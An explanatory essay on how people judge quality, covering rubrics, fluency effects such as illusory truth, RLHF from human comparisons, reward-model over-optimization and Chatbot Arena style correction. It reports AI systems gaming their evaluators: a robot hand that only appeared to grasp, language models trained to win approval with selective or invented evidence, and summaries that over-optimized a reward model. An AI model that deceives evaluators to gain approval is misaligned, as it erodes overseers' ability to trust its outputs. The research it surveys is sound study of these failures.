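A lawyer who gets a memo scored 14 out of 20 on written criteria can see where it lost points. If it lost one for omitting the deadline for filing a motion, the lawyer can check the memo and may find that the deadline is on page four and the scorer missed it. With a comparison, the lawyer learns only that somebody preferred another memo.

When a student appeals a grade based on comparative judgment, the exam board can repeat the comparisons, but it can't point to the part of the essay that lowered the grade. The score depends on a dozen or more choices by judges who gave no reasons, and on how well the other essays in those pairs did against still others. A teacher can't use the score to tell the student what to improve either.

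Rubrics also let people argue about the standard before anyone applies it. While writing one, a law firm's partners may discover that one wants a memo to recommend a course of action and another wants it to stay neutral. They can then write their choice into the rubric, and every scorer has to follow it. If the partners only compared memos in pairs, they could keep rewarding different things without noticing that they disagreed.

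Sometimes it matters more whether work is acceptable than whether it is better than other work. Suppose two memos both overlook a clause that lets the other side cancel the deal. A judge comparing them will still pick a winner. A scorer using a rubric will fail both, but only if whoever wrote the rubric thought to include the clause.

Even with a rubric, scorers may not judge each criterion separately. A good general impression can raise the marks for every criterion, which is called a halo effect. The scores then look like reasons for a verdict that in fact came first, as Friedländer suspected of Morelli's use of ears to attribute paintings. Averaging many scorers' marks won't help if they share the same impression or if the rubric leaves out something important.

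The same features make rubrics attractive to engineers, who use them as rewards when training AI systems. Yang and colleagues didn't train any systems, so their results don't show which method would produce a better one. But the results are a reason not to assume that a rubric captures what experts value just because experts wrote it.

Judges could combine the methods by reading a rubric before they compare two pieces of work. A law firm could also use written criteria to reject memos with serious omissions, then compare the rest in pairs. A test with memos of equal length would be needed to show whether either arrangement works better than comparisons alone.

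## Easy reading mistaken for truth and quality

Yang and colleagues could test the effect of a memo's length because words are easy to count. Ease of reading is harder to control, since it depends on the reader as well as the page. It is a form of processing fluency, the ease with which people see, hear or understand something. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list sources of fluency such as strong contrast between print and background, readable handwriting, clear fonts, good sound quality and a familiar accent, none of which makes a statement more likely to be true.

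According to the usual explanation, a reader feels that a sentence is easy to take in but doesn't notice why. If she is judging whether the sentence is true, she takes the ease as a sign that it is. If she is judging whether a picture is beautiful or a writer is intelligent, she takes the same feeling as a sign of beauty or intelligence. She wouldn't mention the font if asked for her reasons, just as most of Tsay's participants expected to judge musicians by their sound.

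### Colored statements and repeated ones

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". (Arthur Reber, who invented the letter-string grammars, is a different psychologist.) Half of the cities were well known and half were obscure. The statements appeared on a white screen, where blue and red ones were easy to read and green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students called the harder statements true at about the chance rate, and the easier ones more often.

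The color of the print has no bearing on where Osorno is, so this is a clean test of the idea. But the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect. In a typical experiment, people read trivia statements that few of them could confirm, and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

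Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raised statements' truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of repeated statements would be higher than about 64% of the ratings of new ones. Repetition raised ratings about as much for false statements as for true ones.

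Warning people that some statements might be false made no clear difference. The task people did on first reading mattered much more. The effect was 0.42 if they had first read the statements for an unrelated purpose, such as rating how interesting they were, and only 0.10 if they had judged whether the statements were true. However, Ye and colleagues cite evidence that judging truth at first reading protects people for only about two days.

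Fluency may not be the whole explanation. A rival account is that repeating a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, and people judge it true because those things fit together. This could explain why a paraphrase makes a statement seem as true as exact repetition does, but not why blue print also makes it seem truer, since color adds no links. Both processes might operate when a statement is repeated, which would help to explain why repetition has more effect than color.

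*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used response times to separate the stages of the judgment. People read repeated items faster, as the fluency account predicts, and they also leaned toward answering "true" from the start. Evidence for "true" also seemed to build up faster when the analysis included reading time.

### When people know the answer

Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew whether the statements were true.

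Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how a person judges whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, she searches her memory, and ease influences her only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, she says "true" if the statement feels easy enough and searches her memory only if it doesn't. Suppose a search succeeds 90% of the time, she guesses at random when neither memory nor ease gives her an answer, and repetition raises the chance that she relies on ease from 10% to 20%. Repeating a false statement then raises her chance of calling it true from 5.5% to 6% in the knowledge-first model, and from 14.5% to 24% in the fluency-first model. Their results fitted the fluency-first model better.

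Other psychologists later found that this knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine. After they fixed this, the two models fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well. They then ran an experiment with 198 people that included falsehoods almost nobody would believe. Repetition increased "true" answers to these by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. The knowledge-first model fitted these results much better than the other model.

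So knowledge probably offers some protection, but not much against a statement that merely sounds plausible. In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, a useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Useful hints made the students far more accurate but didn't measurably reduce the effect of repetition. An examiner who knows her subject should therefore make fewer mistakes than a novice, but she may still be more inclined to believe a claim that is familiar.

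### Needlessly long words

Writers often assume that difficult prose makes them look clever. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent (Oppenheimer, 2006, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*).

To find out whether this works, Daniel Oppenheimer took extracts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programs in English. In one version he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and in another only every third one. Seventy-one students each read one extract, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. Their answers, combined on a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), averaged 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the partly altered versions and −2.1 for the fully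 altered ones.

A thesaurus can also produce the wrong word, so the altered essays may simply have been worse. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure, taking a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replacing those of nine letters or more with shorter synonyms. Students rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 after reading the simplified version, compared with 4.26 for the original. The rating should have fallen if swapping words by rule only damaged the prose.

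In another experiment, students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who knew he had written it rated the author's intelligence at 6.5 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after reading the harder one. Those who thought the author was anonymous rated it at 4.7 after the simpler translation and 4.0 after the harder one. On average, the simpler translation raised the rating by about 0.8 points, and Descartes's name raised it by about 1.7.

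These results are weaker than their fame suggests. Oppenheimer's test statistics imply that differences this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time in the admissions experiment, 6% in the Descartes experiment and 5% in the dissertation experiment. It is somewhat reassuring that all three results point in the same direction, but each of these probabilities is at or above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

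Two further experiments found that students thought an author less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read font, but that they overcorrected and judged the author more favorably when the difficulty had an obvious cause unrelated to the author. This is what we would expect if readers normally blame the writer for difficulty that comes from elsewhere, since noticing the real cause should stop them from doing so.

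The students' preference for short words may not have been a good guide to a writer's ability. Oppenheimer cites research in which students who used more long words in their assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. His own results are compatible with this, because many of the long words in his experiments came from a thesaurus, whereas a student who knows a word usually chooses it for a reason.

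### Easy pictures and difficult books

People also prefer things that are easy to perceive. In the three experiments in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998), people judged a picture prettier if a matching image came just before it or if it stood out more sharply from the background. They also liked pictures more when they saw them for longer.

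In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), the same three psychologists turned this into a theory of beauty. They proposed that ease of processing feels pleasant and that people take the pleasure as a response to the object. On this theory, people like symmetrical, high-contrast, typical and familiar shapes because they are easy to process. The pleasure should be strongest when the ease is unexpected and its source isn't obvious. Beauty would then depend on both the object and the viewer's past experience, whereas one of the two common opinions Hume described places it wholly in the mind.

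One objection is that many admired works are difficult. *Ulysses* is much harder to read than an airport thriller, and Beethoven's late quartets are harder to follow than an advertising jingle. The theory can explain this, because practice makes difficult works easier. A trained listener hears a pattern in music that confuses a beginner, and she may enjoy the moment when her own confusion gives way. This would also explain why beginners and experts like different music.

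The answer doesn't cover readers who value a poem because they still find it difficult on the tenth reading. Assuming that they must find it easy in some way would make the theory fit any preference. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure ease separately, for example by reading time, and check whether admirers of a difficult work process it more easily than other people do. Participants in the 1998 experiments rated how pretty or likable an image was, but a critic may agree that a painting is pretty and still think it a poor one.

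### Hard-to-read fonts and other failures

If people are uncritical of text because it is easy to read, making it harder to read might get them to think. Oppenheimer and three colleagues tested this in 2007 on 40 students with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

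Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the result famous. The forum post *Low legibility of Cognitive Reflection Test dramatically improves performance?* quotes him as writing that 90% of the students who read the test in a normal font made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read it in a barely legible one.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers out of three with the readable font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but the paper found little sign that they made anyone reason more carefully. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit at any level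 of ability with numbers, which counts against the suggestion that hard fonts help only people who are good with numbers.

In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people find a statement truer when its language is concrete. Two larger attempts to repeat the experiment, one in person and one online, found effects of only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

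The failure of the font experiment doesn't count against the illusory truth effect, which has far more evidence behind it and doesn't depend on difficult reading improving anyone's thinking. But it does rule out making text harder to read as a simple remedy. An exam board that printed essays in a hard-to-read font would probably not get more careful examiners, and if Oppenheimer's results hold, the examiners might think less of the students.

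### A cue that people learn

Trusting fluency may be reasonable. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), the psychologist Christian Unkelbach proposed that people trust fluency because they have learned that it usually goes with truth. This is plausible for the ease that comes from repetition. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If the people who get it wrong give different answers, the answer a person has heard most often is likely to be right. Repetition misleads when many people make the same mistake, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

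If people learned from experience to associate ease with truth, different experience should be able to reverse the association. Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easily processed ones tended to be false, and afterward they judged such statements less true. The learning carried over from one kind of ease to another. Participants who had learned that statements made easy to read by high color contrast tended to be false later distrusted statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

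Trust in repetition is harder to unlearn than trust in clear print. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, also trained people to connect ease with falseness, and the training worked less well with repeated statements than with print colors. Perhaps this is because people have more experience of repeated statements turning out to be true, and have had little reason to connect the color of print with truth.

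How much a reader should trust fluent writing therefore depends on what she usually reads. In scientific papers, simplicity may be a poor guide. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* analyzed 299 attempts to repeat published studies and found that the studies that held up tended to use more detailed, complex and confident language. In that setting, a confident tone was some evidence that a result was sound.

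### Polish that costs nothing

Fluent prose has been evidence of quality partly because writing it takes effort and some understanding. A person who can explain a merger clearly has probably understood it. But anyone can now have a language model rewrite a muddled report in clear prose without correcting its mistakes.

Suppose a manager receives 200 reports, 100 sound and 100 unsound. 80 of the sound reports and 30 of the unsound ones are well written. She has no time to check them, so she accepts the well-written reports and rejects the clumsy ones. Her staff then start using a language model to polish the clumsy reports, both sound and unsound.

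| Clumsy reports that staff have polished | Well-written reports | Share of these that are sound | Manager's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 73% | 75% |
| Half | 155 | 58% | 62.5% |
| All | 200 | 50% | 50% |

By the last row, her decisions are no better than tossing a coin, although each report is as sound as it was before. In the middle row, only 22% of the 45 remaining clumsy reports are sound, the same share as before anyone used the model. Clumsy writing still gives her good grounds for suspicion, but she sees it less often.

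The manager may not notice the change, because well-written reports are as easy to read as before. Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust ease in a setting where it was associated with false statements. But when every report is polished, ease no longer indicates either good or bad work, and she can discover that only by checking some of the reports she accepted. Otherwise, she may go on treating good prose as evidence of good work, and people who vote on chatbot answers may go on treating an assertive tone as evidence of a good answer.

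## Training machines on human comparisons

The manager's staff misled her by polishing their reports, though they didn't intend to. A system trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can mislead people in the same way. If people choose polished outputs, the system will produce more of them, even if the engineers didn't want polish.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, here the reward model's score. Companies have used the method to train chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude. Three experiments from 2017 to 2022 showed how well it can work and how it can fail. They are dated, since they used simulated robots and language models far weaker than today's, but later research still builds on them.

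### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In reinforcement learning the reward usually comes from a formula, such as the score in a video game. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, although anyone can recognize one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks like this, where people know the right behavior when they see it but may be unable to demonstrate it. They used a simulated robot with one leg, and trained it in a loop:

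1. The robot moved about, at first randomly, while the software recorded it.
2. The software showed a person pairs of clips from these recordings, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the clip that looked more like a backflip, called them equal, or said that they couldn't be compared.
3. The software adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices so far. The model gave every moment of movement a number, and a clip's total served as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula.
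4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changed the robot's behavior to earn more of the predicted reward, which produced new clips to compare.

These steps ran at the same time, so the person kept seeing the robot's recent attempts. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will almost never choose a much worse clip, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that one answer in ten was a random guess, so the predicted chance of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%.

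In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned from about 900 human comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and do another. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which rewarded the robot for rotating backward and gave bonuses for such things as height. A robot trained with this formula also learned to flip, but the researchers found its movement "a lot less elegant".

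The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves and also judged which flip was more elegant, so the backflip was more a demonstration than a fair test. They got firmer evidence from tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the system and used only to measure its performance. The formula gave them an independent check, which judges of essays lack. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the formula itself.

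Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, however, human comparisons worked better than the game's score. An untrained system rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from, but people tended to prefer any clip in which it got closer to overtaking.

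### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the system did much worse. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody was comparing later clips to correct the model.

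OpenAI also reported a failure that more comparisons wouldn't have fixed. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

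Although van Meegeren had to study what Bredius hoped to find before he could fool him, the robot could fool its evaluators without any such understanding, because training made whatever they approved of more common.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They instructed the labelers, the people making the comparisons, to consider qualities such as accuracy and clarity, roughly in order of importance. But they gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another, which they described as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback".

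The labelers were thus learning a tacit standard, which the researchers took care to teach. In an earlier project, labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time, new labelers practiced on pairs of summaries, and for some pairs they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only labelers who agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

On one set of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, the difference could be chance. If one summary in each pair really was better, the researchers could have been right at most 86.5% of the time on average. They agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, but discussion also increased agreement within NIH panels without bringing the panels closer to each other.

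The team used the reward model fitted to these choices, a form of judgmental bootstrapping, to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labelers preferred this model's summaries to the ones people had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. The human summaries were casual notes by Reddit users, so these results don't show that the model could beat a professional editor.

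The reward model also favored longer summaries more strongly than the labelers did. In one test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model.

### What happened when training went too far

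Goldberg's models of clinicians rated patients who had already filled in their questionnaires. A reward model's task is harder because training changes the outputs it has to score, and the new outputs may be unlike any that the labelers compared.

To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved too far from its original behavior. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing an output and the original model's.

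They then trained several models with different penalties, using an earlier version of the reward model. Labelers preferred the summaries after light training to the earlier ones. With heavier training, labelers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be worse. One summary of a Reddit post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Several other summaries used similar phrases and ended with "pls halp".

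This is over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the score after the outputs have started to get worse. The same problem occurred when the researchers selected summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### Over-optimization curves

Tracing the rise and fall precisely would have required many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of these judgments. They then optimized against a smaller model and measured how the gold score changed.

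One way to optimize is to have a language model write n responses and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here α measures how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The score peaks when d is α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 responses gives a gold score of 0.83, the best of 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The scores from reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, d × (α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

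Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the best achievable gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the reward model can't by themselves explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose a response's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above the mean will then, on average, have a true value 2 points above the mean. Choosing higher-scoring responses therefore still improves true quality, though by less than the increase in score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, perhaps because they are largest on unusual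 responses.

Engineers have since developed ways to train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that performance still rises and then falls with these methods, and that the formula describing this pattern in reinforcement learning fits them well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

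Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much training a given number of comparisons can support. They found that the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence from the model's original behavior or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the gain by only about 41%. Letting the model move further from its original behavior than the comparisons support brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule fitted the results better than the alternatives they tried.

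### Ten units of effort

These experiments with gold scores measure how far a reward model departs from its judge. They can't show what happens when the judge is wrong, because they treat the judge's scores as the truth. In the robot hand example, the judges themselves were mistaken, so even a perfect model of them would not have helped.

Suppose that judges value a response at q + 0.5s, where q is its quality and s is its polish. A system has ten units of effort to devote to each response. Each unit adds either 0.2 to quality or 1 to polish, so it raises the judges' valuation by 0.2 if used on quality and by 0.5 if used on polish. Training will therefore push the system to put all its effort into polish.

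| Effort on quality | Effort on polish | Quality | Polish | Judges' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The verdict rises from 2 to 5 while quality falls from 2 to 0. This happens even though the judges care twice as much about a point of quality as about a point of polish, because a point of polish takes a fifth of the effort. Collecting more comparisons would only give a more exact estimate of the 0.5 weight the judges put on polish.

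Judges who partly discount polish may make no difference either. If they lower its weight from 0.5 to 0.3, the system still gains more by spending a unit of effort on polish than on quality. It switches to quality only when the weight falls below 0.2. If the weight stays at 0.5, doubling the quality that a unit of effort produces, to 0.4, also changes nothing, because the unit would have to produce more than 0.5. A technical advance that made quality and polish easier to produce by the same factor wouldn't help.

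The switch is sudden because each unit of effort adds as much as the one before. In practice, the tenth unit of polish probably achieves less than the first. If quality and polish each grow with the square root of the effort put into them, the system puts about 14% of its effort into quality when the judges' weight on polish is 0.5, and 31% when it is 0.3. Better judging then improves the result gradually, though most of the effort still goes into polish.

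### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a similar pattern in language models. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the models were trained to win human approval, people approved of their outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones. Some wrong answers came with selective or invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

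Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They argue that much of the finding may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. But they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The effort example shows why such an incentive could exist, but not how strong it is in practice. Its strength depends on how hard it is to be right and how easily judges can detect mistakes. Evaluators with three minutes may miss mistakes they would catch in an hour.

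### How companies collect comparisons

AI companies usually buy comparisons from firms that manage large workforces of labelers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the process as of 2026, partly from experience. The company and the supplier agree on detailed instructions, and the supplier delivers the comparisons in weekly batches. A smaller contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. The company often throws away much of the early data while the two sides work out what they want. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons they never use in a finished model.

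A labeler typically holds a conversation with a model, sees two replies and marks which is better and by how much, for example on a five-point or eight-point scale. Engineers usually keep only which reply was better before they train the reward model. The preferred reply is not necessarily correct, because both may have been wrong.

Companies also collect judgments from their customers. ChatGPT has shown some users two replies and asked which they prefer, other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators record which of several pictures a user selects. Some companies train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Small details of presentation can affect what users choose. Lambert mentions that people may think a model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

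Engineers try to collect comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, or a close relative of it, because different models write differently. This fits what Christiano and colleagues learned from *Pong*, and it means a company can't buy one set of comparisons and rely on it forever. Labelers' biases also pass into the trained model. A reply's opening words, length and formatting can influence their choices too much. Lambert says that biases about length and formatting are easier to detect and correct than subtler ones.

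### AI judges in place of people

A company can also have another language model choose between the two replies, then train on its choices as if a person had made them. This saves much of the cost and trouble of hiring labelers, and many teams new to the method use AI judges or ready-made reward models instead of collecting their own human data. Lambert expects AI judges to take over more of the work, but says nobody outside the companies knows the split between human and AI judgments in the latest models' training data.

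As with AI reviewers at conferences, if two AI judges both prefer long answers, comparing their judgments won't reveal that preference. Research on over-optimization has a similar gap. The 2024 study of direct training measured success by GPT-4's preferences, and Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so neither study shows when people would have started to dislike the outputs.

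For some tasks, engineers can replace the judge with a mechanical check. They can pair a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one and record the correct one as the winner. They can also ask a model for two poems about a goldfish, one in which every sentence starts with "g" and one without that condition, and count the first as the better answer to the full request. A program can check the letters but can't tell whether the poem is good, so engineers still need a judge for qualities like that. Some now have the judge score each answer against a written rubric.

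## Chatbot votes and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

A program can check that every sentence of a poem starts with "g", but AI companies can't use one to find out which chatbot people prefer. Since 2023 the public has voted on that question at a website called Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The research organization LMSYS ran it at first.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a request, and the site shows answers from two models labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't favor a company they admire.

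The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each chatbot's opponents. On the leaderboard's scale, a chatbot should win about 64% of its contests against one that scores 100 points lower, and about 52% against one that scores 17 points lower.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 240,000 votes and reported that visitors agreed well with expert raters. But if both groups like long answers, that shared preference will also make them agree.

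### Correcting for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked far higher on ChatBotArena than many people expected, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looks at contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and notes that GPT-4o-mini used a lot of lists and line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

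LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate the effect of style from the rest. The method, called style control, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. For each feature, LMSYS took the difference between the two answers, divided it by their sum, and put the result on a common scale. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is thus only slightly longer than one of 500, with a ratio of 0.02, while one of 40 is much longer than one of 20, with a ratio of 0.33. The model becomes

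P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

As before, a and b are the models' scores. Each z is the difference in one style feature, and each g measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The regression estimates the scores and the g values together. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the g for length accounts for that preference, so that preference no longer raises the scores of models that write long answers.

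The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, a one-unit advantage raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in lists raises the chance for the answer with more lists to less than 51%. But answers with many lists also tend to be long, and when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111.

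The corrections changed some models' ranks considerably. (Models can share a rank.)

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Claude 3 Opus rose more when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone than for length alone, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. A coefficient measures how voters respond to a feature in general, but how far a model moves also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' and how close their scores are. With both corrections, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard requests, although LMSYS announced that it had risen substantially.

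LMSYS warned that these results are observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, so correcting for length can take away credit the model deserved. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with lawyers' preference for longer memos, and reduced it by making the weaker memos longer. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials too.

The correction also covers only the listed features. LMArena later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that recent models were more expressive than earlier ones.

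### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the ranked version was different from the one Meta released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the ranked one's expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had labelled the leaderboard version "experimental", but many people had assumed it was the same as the public one.

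LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could see the difference. It said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The votes for the experimental version were genuine, and the people who cast them probably preferred its answers. But a programmer choosing a model to download could learn little from those votes about the version he would get. He also can't infer much about how well either version writes code from people's liking for lively conversation.

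### Picking the best of 27 entries

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They examined 2 million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in such contests, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and published a score only for the version they preferred. It counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

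A company that enters several models and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone, because each score rests on a limited number of votes. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would get scores at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a company that can choose its entry benefits from this kind of error. With the same margins, the highest score among 27 identical entries would be about 22 points too high on average.

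Arena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 entries adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more people vote. It objected that Singh and colleagues got a much larger gain from a simulation in which they chose the spread of scores themselves. Their figures for that gain are also inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

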